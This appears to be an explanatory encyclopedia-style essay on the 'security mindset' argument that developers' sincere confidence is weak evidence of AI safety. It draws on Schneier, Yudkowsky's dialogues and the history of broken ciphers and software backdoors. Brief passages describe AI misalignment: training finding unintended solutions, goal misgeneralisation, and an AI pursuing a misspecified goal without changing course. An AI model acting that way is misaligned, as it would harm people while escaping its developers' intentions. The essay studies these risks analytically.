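# The security mindset argument that good intentions cannot make AI systems safe

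## The claim, its three readings and the terms it uses

The security mindset argument holds that people who sincerely want to build a safe AI system, and sincerely believe they have, may still be wrong, and that their sincerity gives outsiders little reason to believe the system is safe. It is used in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The argument comes from computer security, where engineers learned to discount a designer's own assurance that a system would withstand attack. Writers on AI began to adopt it around 2001. Its fullest statement is a pair of fictional dialogues published in November 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

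MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the second of the two dialogues, illustrates the argument with a company building drones that will fly around buying and selling goods in countries with weak markets. An investor worries that somebody might fool the drones into handing out money. The founder tells her that of course the company won't program the drones to give money to just anyone. She repeats this to a security engineer, who finds it alarming. The engineer says the founder is "imagining how his system could work as he intends" and has not begun to imagine how it might do something else. A swindler will look for a message, a price or a sequence of trades that the programmers never thought about and that makes the drones pay, and the founder's answer does not address those.

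The engineer believes the founder is sincere. "I'm sure Mr. Topaz is trying to build secure merchant drones, too", the engineer says near the end, adding that succeeding is the hard part. The argument as a whole also includes no accusation of bad faith against developers, since people need no special argument to distrust a dishonest company.

### Schneier's description of the security mindset

The engineer's habit of thought is called the security mindset, a name that predates the dialogues. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and writer on security, described it in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), a short essay for the magazine *Wired*. The essay begins with a children's ant farm, made by Uncle Milton Industries, that Schneier once opened with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could post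 some. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

Whoever designed the card presumably pictured a child writing down their own address, but it works just as well for someone who writes down a neighbour's. The company therefore runs a service for posting insects to unwilling strangers, though no one there set out to create one. The harm is slight, but *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that security professionals try to eliminate even failures that look harmless, because a clever attacker can often combine several of them into something dangerous.

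Schneier drew a general contrast from such cases. Good engineering, he wrote, involves thinking about how things can be made to work, while "the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". When he reprinted the essay on his blog five days later as *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008), several readers objected that any competent engineer studies failure. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as damage from a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. His reply preserves most of Schneier's contrast, though it implies that the line between the professions is less clear than Schneier's sentence suggests.

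Schneier also attributed the poor security of voting machines, payment cards, medical devices and internet protocols to designers who were so busy making these things work that they never stopped to notice how they might fail. He was describing a fault of attention, which a conscientious designer can have as easily as a careless one. When a reader asked whether the security mindset and the criminal mindset were alike, Schneier answered that they were deeply similar and differed in how a person acts on them. If he is right, the skill and the motive vary independently, so a thief may have the security mindset and a well-meaning designer may lack it.

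Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), the first of his dialogues, widened the term. It describes imagining particular attacks and blocking each one as only "ordinary paranoia". The full security mindset also includes finding the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them.

### Developers, adversaries and optimisation pressure

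A developer is a company or person that builds an AI system. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, and most of the dispute concerns these few firms. California defined the term in law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

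A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons or a rule that two people must approve a release. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise defines a safeguard as a measure "intended to prevent" harm. By this definition, a measure that fails every time is still a safeguard, so a developer's list of safeguards is not evidence that any of them work.

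AI alignment is the task of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. The task exists because developers train modern AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They set an objective, and a training process adjusts the model until it scores well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two ways alignment can fail. In goal misspecification, the developer writes down an objective that only imperfectly captures what it intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. Both definitions assume that the developer intended a different goal, possibly a good one.

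In computer security, threats usually come from an adversary. One definition under *adversary* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers any person, group or government that does harm or intends to. Another covers anyone who works to defeat the protections around information, and doesn't mention motive. A threat model describes what needs protecting, who or what might attack it, by which routes, and what defences are in the way. NIST's *threat modeling* entry includes modelling both the attack and the defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the idea to any way an AI system might be exploited, misused "or otherwise cause harm", which can include harm without an attacker.

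That room matters because Yudkowsky's version of the argument does not depend on there being an enemy. He holds that systems are hard to secure because of optimisation pressure, meaning any process, human or not, that searches many possibilities for a particular outcome and so finds rare states that chance would miss. MIRI's first dialogue illustrates this with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and so can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input then has about one chance in 10^2300 of being bad, and a computer that tried a billion random inputs every second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program can instead reason their way to the fault, and may find it in an afternoon.

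A training process also searches. It tries an enormous number of possible settings for a model and keeps those that score well, whether or not they do so in the way the developer intended. How closely this resembles an attack is one of the main points in dispute, and critics reject the comparison in whole or in part. The definition establishes only that the arithmetic applies to any strong search, whoever or whatever conducts it.

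### What "good intentions" covers

People who say that a developer means well may be crediting it with honesty, with concern about harm, or with confidence that its precautions will work. A developer can easily have one of these without the others. It can honestly admit that it does not know whether its model is safe. It can worry a great deal about catastrophe and still choose its precautions badly. It can also be confident in its precautions while caring little about anyone outside the company.

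Honesty, concern and confidence also leave different evidence, and an investigator can look for all three without examining the safeguard itself. The investigator can test a company's honesty by comparing its public statements with its internal documents. They can judge its concern by what it gives up, such as when it delays a product or loses a contract, and its confidence by what it is willing to release.

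California's statute draws the same distinction. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely calls its model safe on grounds that no sensible person would accept meets only the first condition, so the exemption does not cover its statement.

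In the security mindset argument, good intentions combine concern, a developer's sincere wish that its system do no harm, with confidence, its sincere belief that its precautions will work. The argument assumes that the developer has both, which is the case most favourable to the developer, and draws its conclusions about the system from there.

### The three readings

Writers have drawn at least three conclusions from this starting point that differ greatly in strength. Much of the dispute comes from people defending one conclusion while their opponents attack another.

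On the weak reading, good intentions are not enough to make a system safe. One well-documented case in which a sincere and careful developer's system did harm would prove this, and every kind of engineering has such cases. Hardly anyone denies the weak reading, which is as true of bridges and medicines as of AI. It settles little, because a developer can accept it and point to the safeguards it has in addition to good intentions.

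The middle reading concerns those safeguards. It says that a developer's sincere confidence is not evidence that they work. Probability theory gives "evidence" an exact sense here. An outsider who learns that a developer is confident should revise the odds that the safeguards work as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of confidence if the safeguards work ÷ chance of confidence if they fail)

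Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of developers with working safeguards are confident in them, and so are 90 per cent of developers with faulty ones. The fraction is then about 1.06, and learning that a developer is confident raises a 50 per cent estimate that the safeguards work to about 51 per cent. If only 20 per cent of developers with faulty safeguards were confident, the fraction would be 4.75 and the estimate would rise to about 83 per cent. So the middle reading is essentially a claim about how often developers with faulty safeguards feel sure of them.

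There are two reasons to expect that the answer is "very often". First, companies seldom release a product they believe is broken, so the makers of nearly all released products felt confident in them, whatever their quality. Second, in the kilobyte example, a developer who checks the program on a billion random inputs will see no failures whether it is sound or has 10^100 bad inputs, and so will be equally confident in both cases. Taken literally, the middle reading is still too strong, because it requires the fraction to be exactly one, and developers presumably suspect problems in their worst work. A fraction close to one is enough to support the practical conclusion that outsiders should look for evidence other than the developers' confidence.

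Under the middle reading, a developer's test results and record of surviving attacks still count as evidence, and they are equally good evidence whether the developer is optimistic or pessimistic. Researchers could test this reading by collecting safeguards that their makers had publicly trusted and others that their makers had doubted, having capable outsiders attack them, and comparing how often each kind held. If the trusted safeguards held much more often, the reading would be wrong. If the reading is right, it supports external audits, in which people who do not work for a developer examine its systems or practices. It also supports safety cases, which are written, reviewable arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

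The strong reading says that a well-meaning project whose leaders lack the security mindset has almost no chance of building a safe system. Yudkowsky's engineer says in the first dialogue that people without it "always fail" at securing a complex system, and in the second puts the odds against the drone company at a million to one. That figure is a character's estimate about an imaginary firm and is not based on data. MIRI's second dialogue also allows that for a very simple system, a merely careful programmer using standard parts that professionals have already checked might "not do too horribly". The claim of near-certain failure applies only to new and complicated systems under strong optimisation pressure, which is how Yudkowsky sees advanced AI.

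Evidence for the strong reading would have to come from comparing projects led by people with the mindset to projects led by people without it. That requires some way of recognising the mindset before anyone knows how a project turned out. Otherwise the claim is circular, since one could always say that the leaders of failed projects lacked the mindset and the leaders of successful ones had it. Such a measure is hard to find. In *The security mindset*, a peer-reviewed study of the idea, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues describe a "so-called" mindset characteristic of some security professionals, who believe that it gives them an advantage in their work. That belief is a reasonable place to start an inquiry, but it is also sincere confidence, which on the middle reading should not be relied on. A few complex systems that had withstood determined attack under leaders without the mindset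 would seriously weaken the strong reading.

Much also depends on whether people can learn the mindset. Yudkowsky's engineer doubts that many can, and says that anyone who does not show even ordinary paranoia unprompted "cannot do security, period". Schneier thought the mindset much harder to teach than a technical specialism such as cryptography, but he praised an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. Kohno's students practised by writing security reviews of everyday things. One student, who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, realised that a thief could do the same. Schneier wrote that anyone could exercise the mindset simply by trying to look at the world as an attacker would. If so, a well-meaning founder who lacks it could learn at least some of it, and the odds against his project would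 depend on whether he did.

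## 1883 to 2026: cryptography stops relying on secret designs and on designers' confidence

Cryptography, the design of methods for keeping messages secret, has a long record of what happens when people rely on a designer's confidence. Cryptographers have published ciphers and attacks on them for well over a century, so it is often possible to find out who vouched for a design, how long it lasted and who broke it. Most of these designers were honest, but cryptographers learned to discount their assurances, mainly because honest designers kept being wrong.

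A cipher has a method and a key. The method is the general procedure, such as moving every letter some number of places along the alphabet. The key is the particular setting, such as three places, that the sender and receiver have privately agreed on.

### Kerckhoffs and the captured codebook

In the early 1880s, the French army used a codebook, a secret dictionary that turned words and phrases into numbers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that the army should give it up. Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023). General Lewal, a former head of the army's staff college, had declared ciphers that keep changing their alphabet unreadable, or nearly so. Kerckhoffs was amazed that professors recommended systems for wartime use that a moderately experienced codebreaker would solve in under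 an hour.

Kerckhoffs put this confidence down to lack of practice. France had closed the offices that secretly opened and deciphered other people's post, and hardly anyone had studied codebreaking since. He reported that during the Russo-Turkish war, the war ministry received an enciphered dispatch while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it, and his son deciphered the dispatch within hours. The ministry had presumably trusted that cipher as much as it would have trusted a good one, since nobody there had been trying to break it, which is the situation the middle reading describes.

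Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, dictionaries and machines used to apply the method, and the key still had to stay secret.

He wrote that a secret held by too many people is at risk in every battle that any of them fights, and that one can see this without inventing phantoms or doubting the honesty of junior staff. For example, if each holder of a codebook had a 2 per cent chance of losing it to the enemy during a campaign, the secret would survive about 90 per cent of the time with five holders, but less than 2 per cent of the time with 200, even if all 200 were loyal and careful.

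Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that people can remember the key without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who cite the second requirement often forget this one. If a cipher meets it, an army that loses a key can choose a new one the same day, whereas replacing a lost codebook means printing and distributing another. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

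The opposite approach is security through obscurity, which fails once the attacker learns how the system works. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also wanted officers to learn codebreaking, because he thought they would stop making the blunders that give away the keys of good ciphers only if they did. An army that followed his advice would no longer need to trust every holder of the equipment to keep it safe. It also wouldn't have to take the inventor's word, because anyone could attack the method and report what happened.

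### Shannon's assumption about the enemy

Claude Shannon, an American mathematician at Bell Labs, built the same idea into a mathematical theory. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he assumed that the enemy knows the method in use and the probability of each key, and lacks only the key. Later writers shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the method. He replied that the choice of method can be treated as part of the key. If the enemy is unsure which of three methods the sender used, he can try all three, which at most triples his work. Adding one random letter to the key multiplies the number of keys by 26. Hiding the method therefore adds less security than slightly lengthening the key, even while the method stays hidden. A designer who assumes that the enemy knows the system also does not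 have to guess how much the enemy has learned. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

Shannon's theory also showed why a large number of keys is weak grounds for confidence in a cipher. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys. But English is so regular that, he estimated, about 30 letters of an intercepted message are usually enough to leave only one sensible solution.

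Kerckhoffs thought that no cipher meeting his requirements could be mathematically unbreakable. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy is possible, but only with at least as many possible keys as possible messages. In practice the key must be as long as everything the correspondents will ever send, which is too long for any officer to remember. Practical ciphers use short keys and rely on the claim that breaking them would take too much work. Nobody has proved that claim for any cipher in everyday use. Cryptographers accept these ciphers because capable people have tried to break them and failed, so confidence in a cipher depends heavily on who tried and how hard.

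### Three design principles from 1975

Computers made the problem harder, since an attacker could now be an ordinary user of the same machine. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described security as a "negative kind of requirement". An airline can show that its booking system makes bookings by making one, but to show that nobody can misuse the system, it would have to anticipate every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that every exercise in breaking into large general-purpose systems had succeeded, and that even systems built with security as a major aim had flaws. Since no one knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles for making flaws fewer and less serious.

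Open design is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to computers. A mechanism's security should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the design. Reviewers can then study the design without making the system less secure, and a sceptical customer can check it instead of trusting the supplier.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for this in security because a flaw that lets the wrong person in does not show up in normal use. Normal users do not try to get in where they shouldn't. Years of trouble-free service are therefore weak evidence that a program is secure, and someone has to read it line by line, which is feasible only if the program is short. The owner can then rely on the inspection instead of trusting that the original programmer was careful.

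A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless a rule grants it. Suppose an administrator sets the rules for 1,000 files and forgets ten. The people who need those ten files cannot open them, and their complaints reveal the mistake. If the system allowed access by default, anybody could read the ten files and nobody would complain. With fail-safe defaults, the owner does not have to trust the administrator to have thought of everything.

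Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that two of the three principles, open design and fail-safe defaults, were thriving, but that the industry had left economy of mechanism "far behind". He explained that companies earn money by adding features, and each feature makes the system more complicated. A Unix computer of the 1970s served a dozen people with one megabyte of memory, while a desktop computer of 2012 easily used a thousand times that for one person. Much of today's software is open for anyone to read, but there is far too much for anyone to read it all carefully.

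### Ciphers that their designers could not break

A programmer who invents a cipher without training often arrives at some version of the repeating-key XOR cipher. Computers store letters as numbers, and XOR compares two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. To encrypt the letter "A" with the key letter "K", the sender combines 65 (1000001 in binary) with 75 (1001011). They differ in two places, so the result is 0001010, or 10. The receiver combines 10 with "K" to get "A" back.

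The operation also works in reverse. Anyone who guesses that the 10 stands for "A" can combine 10 with 65 and get 75, which is the key letter "K". If the key "KEY" is repeated to cover the message "ATTACK", the enciphered message is 10, 17, 13, 10, 6, 18. An enemy who guesses that the message starts with "ATT" can recover "KEY" from the first three numbers, then read the rest and every other message sent with that key. Even without a guess, the enemy can see that 10 appears twice, three places apart. This suggests that the same letter was combined with the same part of the key both times, and so that the key may be three letters long.

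The inventor may have reasoned differently. A key of ten random capital letters has about 1.4 × 10^14 possibilities, and a computer testing a million a second would take more than four years to try them all. The arithmetic is correct, but it would matter only if there were no other way to break the cipher. The inventor has not considered an attacker who gives up on trying every key and looks for another method.

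Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the widely used encryption program PGP, made a similar mistake as a student. In *Beware of Snake Oil*, Zimmermann (1991) recalls devising what he believed was a brilliant encryption scheme in the early 1970s. It added a stream of random-looking numbers, produced by a simple formula, to the message. This defeated frequency analysis, in which a codebreaker looks for the most common letters, and he thought even government agencies could not break the scheme. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in easy codebreaking. An attacker who guesses part of the message can subtract it from the encrypted text to get part of the stream, and can often use that to work out the formula and the rest. Zimmermann had blocked the attack he knew about, which Yudkowsky would later call ordinary paranoia.

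Bruce Schneier gave the best-known statement of this kind of error. In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone, from an amateur to the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The hard part is making one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. Schneier's point is that people who fail to break their own cipher take the failure as evidence that it is strong. In *Schneier's Law*, he traces the observation back to the mathematician Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1864 that everyone even slightly acquainted with codebreaking is convinced that he can construct a cipher nobody else can read.

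Failure to break a cipher is better evidence of its strength when the attacker is more skilled. Suppose an amateur would fail to break 99 out of 100 weak ciphers. His failure to break his own then multiplies the odds that it is strong by about 1.01. If an expert team would fail to break only 20 out of 100 weak ciphers, its failure multiplies the odds by five. Both figures are invented, but they illustrate why Schneier asks designers what they have broken. He and his colleagues spent more than 1,000 hours attacking their own cipher, Twofish, and he thought its strength came more from that analysis than from the design. According to Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, a client with no such experience insisted on designing his own cipher, and Schneier's firm broke it in a day and the client's repaired version in two days.

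Schneier also conceded that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers. That counts a little against the strong reading, although a cipher is far simpler than the systems Yudkowsky applies that reading to. Schneier gave some weight to a designer's opinion too, writing that if one of the world's best cryptographers cannot break his own cipher, other people should look at it.

Large organisations with much at stake have made the same mistake as students. The German Enigma machine of the Second World War scrambled letters by passing an electric current through a set of rotating wheels. Its makers had added a reflector, which sent the current back through the wheels by another route. This let operators encipher and decipher with the same setting, and it looked like extra scrambling. But because the current could never return the way it came, no letter could be enciphered as itself.

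British codebreakers used this by guessing a phrase that a message probably contained, such as a standard weather heading, and sliding it along the enciphered text. If any letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the text, they could rule out that position. A wrong position for a 20-letter phrase has a probability of about (25/26)^20, or 46 per cent, of producing no such match. The additional part therefore made the machine easier to break, because it let codebreakers eliminate more than half of the wrong positions by eye.

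### Public contests between experts

These failures came from amateurs and armies, and specialists might do better. Public contests organised by NIST, the US standards institute, provide evidence on this. Entrants had to publish their designs, and every team had a motive to attack its rivals.

The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) had 15 entries in August 1998. Two months later Schneier reported that his team, which had entered Twofish, already had attacks on two of the others. Cryptographers including Eli Biham and Adi Shamir attacked Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. In a newsgroup post from the conference, a designer of another entry, FROG, admitted to being apprehensive about presenting it. The designer wrote of not having looked into the competing designs beforehand and now finding FROG more unconventional than expected.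 David Wagner, Niels Ferguson and Schneier later published an attack on FROG.

In 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It has held up well. In 2011 researchers found an attack on its 128-bit version about four times faster than trying every key, which is still far too slow to be practical. Smith notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had resisted open designs for decades, now uses AES for classified information.

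NIST ran its next contest to find SHA-3, a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. It accepted 51 entries in 2008, and the designers of about ten soon conceded that others had broken their designs. Ronald Rivest's team at MIT told NIST in 2009 that its entry, MD6, was not ready. Nobody had broken MD6, but the team could not prove that a version fast enough for the contest would resist an important type of attack. NIST selected Keccak in 2012, and Daemen was again one of the designers. His success in both contests suggests that some designers are better than others, as Schneier's rule implies.

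In 2017, NIST accepted 69 entries to a contest for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that would withstand a large quantum computer. Such a computer could break most of the public-key encryption then in use. Many of the entrants were leading researchers, and other leading researchers followed the contest for years.

Rainbow, a digital signature method from 2005, had reached the final round. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which describes how to recover a secret key for one of the proposed versions in an average of 53 hours. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, advanced to a further round of study on 5 July 2022. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had posted an attack that broke its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem about geometric objects that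 few cryptographers had studied. SIKE's designers accepted the result and told people to stop using SIKE.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had helped to design several entries and has often criticised NIST, counted the broken entries. He treated an entry as broken if known attacks on its smallest proposed version needed less work than breaking AES with a 128-bit key. By that measure, attackers had broken 33 of the 69 entries (48 per cent). They had broken 12 of the 48 entries that were still unbroken at the end of the first round (25 per cent), and 10 of the 28 original entries that NIST selected for the second (36 per cent). NIST's selections thus did somewhat worse than the full group of entries unbroken after the first round. This does not show that NIST chose badly, because the numbers are small and researchers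 spend more effort attacking designs that are still under consideration.

Bernstein's count supports the middle reading, even though it includes entries that fell only slightly short of their claims as well as complete collapses such as SIKE. By entering such a contest, people with reputations to lose publicly express confidence in their designs, and they did so for the designs that failed as well as those that lasted. The designers of MD6, which nobody had broken, and FROG, which was broken, voiced doubts about their work, but two cases are too few to show whether doubt is any more informative than confidence. The contests provide less evidence about the strong reading. Nearly all the entrants had the security mindset by any ordinary standard, so their failures show that having it is not enough, but don't show what happens to people without it.

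When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, they planned for the possibility that it would fail. They combined it with an established method so that an attacker would have to break both, which let them test a promising design without relying on its security. SIKE was later broken, but this did not by itself expose that traffic.

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, based on the entries Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+. In March 2025 it selected HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for the Kyber-based standard, and expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027. It was then still preparing a signature standard based on Falcon. A backup is sensible given the record, because a break in the mathematics behind Kyber would probably not break HQC.

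### When the toolmaker or the standards body may be dishonest

The designers discussed so far meant well. Open design also offers some protection against designers who don't, but people can inspect a published program and still run a different one. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, showed how this can happen in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

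Thompson described altering a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the instructions a machine runs. Whenever the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, it inserted a secret password that let him in. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice that, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. He then translated the altered compiler once, installed it and deleted the alterations from the source code. From then on, the compiler's clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which still inserted the password when it translated clean source code for the login program.

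Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not write entirely themselves, which taken literally would rule out using computers. In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a less drastic answer, a method of checking a compiler by rebuilding it with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results bit by bit. The check can still fail if somebody has corrupted both compilers in the same way, but the user no longer has to trust either maker alone.

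Dual_EC_DRBG raised doubts about NIST, the standards body that included it in a standard in 2006 with the NSA's involvement. It generated the unpredictable numbers from which computers make keys, using two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Nobody explained where the points had come from. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s, outputs most of the digits of the point s × Q, and uses s × P to make its next secret number.

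In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could predict future outputs if they knew a number d such that P = d × Q. That person could take an output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for its missing digits, and multiply each candidate point by d. For the right candidate, d × (s × Q) equals s × P, which reveals the next secret number and every output after it. About 32 bytes of output would be enough. Finding d from P and Q is believed to be practically impossible.

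Open design had partly worked, because outsiders found the danger about a year after publication. But they could not learn from the standard whether anyone had d, and Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone did. NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and removed it in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a contract that made the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly putting a back door in its products.

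The NSA had come under similar suspicion in the 1970s, when IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard. Critics feared that the agency had planted a weakness in the cipher's unexplained tables. Around 1990, Biham and Shamir rediscovered a powerful attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known of the attack and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The critics were wrong about the tables, though right that the key was too short. Because the agency worked in secret, outsiders could not reliably tell whether it was helping or harming them. Cryptographers now prefer constants that come from a public recipe, such as the digits of pi, because this gives designers much less room to hide a weakness.

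### Where secrecy helps and where openness fails

Open design has never had universal support. Saltzer and Schroeder recorded the view of people used to military security, who agreed that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance but still wanted to keep its design secret, because secrecy makes an attack harder and increases the attacker's risk of detection. The NSA's Skipjack cipher gives this view some support. The agency declassified it in June 1998, according to Schneier's review of that year. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full cipher. Skilled people working in secret had produced a sound design, although outsiders had no good way of knowing that until they saw it.

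In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire examined when disclosure helps security and when secrecy does. He began with two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, the cryptographer's "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". He argued that disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, but how much it helps each varies from case to case. Publishing a military plan helps the enemy a great deal and one's own side hardly at all. Publishing a cipher tells attackers little beyond what they would discover anyway, and brings in people who can find and repair its faults.

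Swire explains the difference largely by how often attackers can try. A pit covered with leaves works well against the first intruder but badly against the hundredth, if earlier ones survived and told others about it. Hiding a defence is therefore most useful when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each attempt and do not share what they learn, and the defender can change the arrangement between attempts. Software sold to millions of people fails to meet most of these conditions, because an attacker can buy a copy and experiment unobserved for as long as he likes. Whether AI developers should publish their safeguards depends partly on the same conditions. In Swire's account, Kerckhoffs's principle is a very good rule for ciphers and mass-market software but a poor one for troop movements.

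Openness also has limits where it does apply, because people who are free to inspect a design may not inspect it well. Zimmermann warned PGP's users that even an experienced cryptographer reading the source code could miss a subtle weakness. In 1978, for example, Schroeder and Roger Needham published a procedure by which two computers on a network could confirm each other's identity. Its core was only three short messages, and specialists studied it for years. In 1995, 17 years after publication, Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest user could pass messages between two others and impersonate one of them to the other.

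Larger programs get less attention per line. In March 2012, a new version of OpenSSL, the free software that protected a large share of the world's websites, introduced a fault. The program did not check that a message was as long as its sender claimed, so an attacker could overstate the length and receive whatever came next in the computer's memory, sometimes including secret keys. The code was public, but two years passed before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently reported the fault, now known as Heartbleed.

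An attacker can exploit the assumption that somebody else is checking. Over more than two years, a contributor calling himself Jia Tan did useful work on xz Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, until its overworked maintainer gave him authority to publish releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan hid a back door in two releases, with part of it in files that were not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long.

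## 2001 to 2016: the security mindset enters AI safety

The first long work on making advanced AI safe was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published by the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. It described how to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose actions would benefit people and not harm them. Unlike cryptographers, who plan against an enemy, Yudkowsky told readers not to think of AI as one.

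### Friendly AI and the adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky thought films had taught people to treat AI like a resentful servant they must bind with careful orders. He compared this to folk tales in which a spirit grants a wish in a way that ruins the person who made it. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", he wrote, but people with this "adversarial attitude" add safeguard after safeguard against things that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong.

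His alternative relied on the fact that people do not misread their own wishes. Someone who decides to cross a street does not worry about mistaking that decision for an order to pave the street. He therefore argued that programmers should aim for an AI that forms the wishes they would form, which he called "unity of will", instead of one that merely obeys. Such an AI would help its programmers build safeguards against its own faults. For example, it would want protection against stray radiation that could alter its memory and therefore its goals.

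Yudkowsky objected to suspicion of the AI's motives, but parts of his book come close to the security mindset. He ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would stop working as the AI improved. Shannon had made a similar assumption about enemy codebreakers, and Yudkowsky applied it to a system that he hoped would never be an enemy. He also asked programmers to be suspicious of their own work and to stay "professionally paranoid" about the risks even when all the evidence so far was reassuring.

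In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not managed this himself. He recalled that even after he took up the problem of Friendly AI, he did not emotionally believe that he could fail, much like a teenager who won't wear a seat belt. He had also been reluctant to stop work and admit what he didn't know, partly because he wanted to be able to say that he was ready to start coding. If his memory of his state of mind seven years earlier is accurate, he was overconfident about AI design even while writing a long warning about such overconfidence.

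### Philosophical failure and technical failure

Yudkowsky (2006) made mistaken confidence central to his case in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. He argued that few people would press a button that they knew would cause a catastrophe, but that people might well press it if they were sure it did something else. He saw the danger in researchers who built a working AI without understanding it and believed that it would be friendly. In his view, researchers' ignorance of how to build a friendly AI was not deadly in itself if they were aware of it.

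He described two overlapping ways they could be wrong. Philosophical failure means building the wrong thing, so that it would not help anyone even if it worked as designed. Technical failure means the system does not work the way its makers think it does.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, or anyone's favourite political system. Many early communists, he wrote, were honest and intelligent idealists who expected workers to have shorter hours and more money. An idealist who gave an AI this goal would have specified a means instead of the end, which was better lives. The AI would have no reason to change course if it learned that communism was making people miserable. The idealist's concern for workers does nothing to prevent this, and may make it more likely, since people who care deeply about an outcome are often attached to their plan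 for reaching it.

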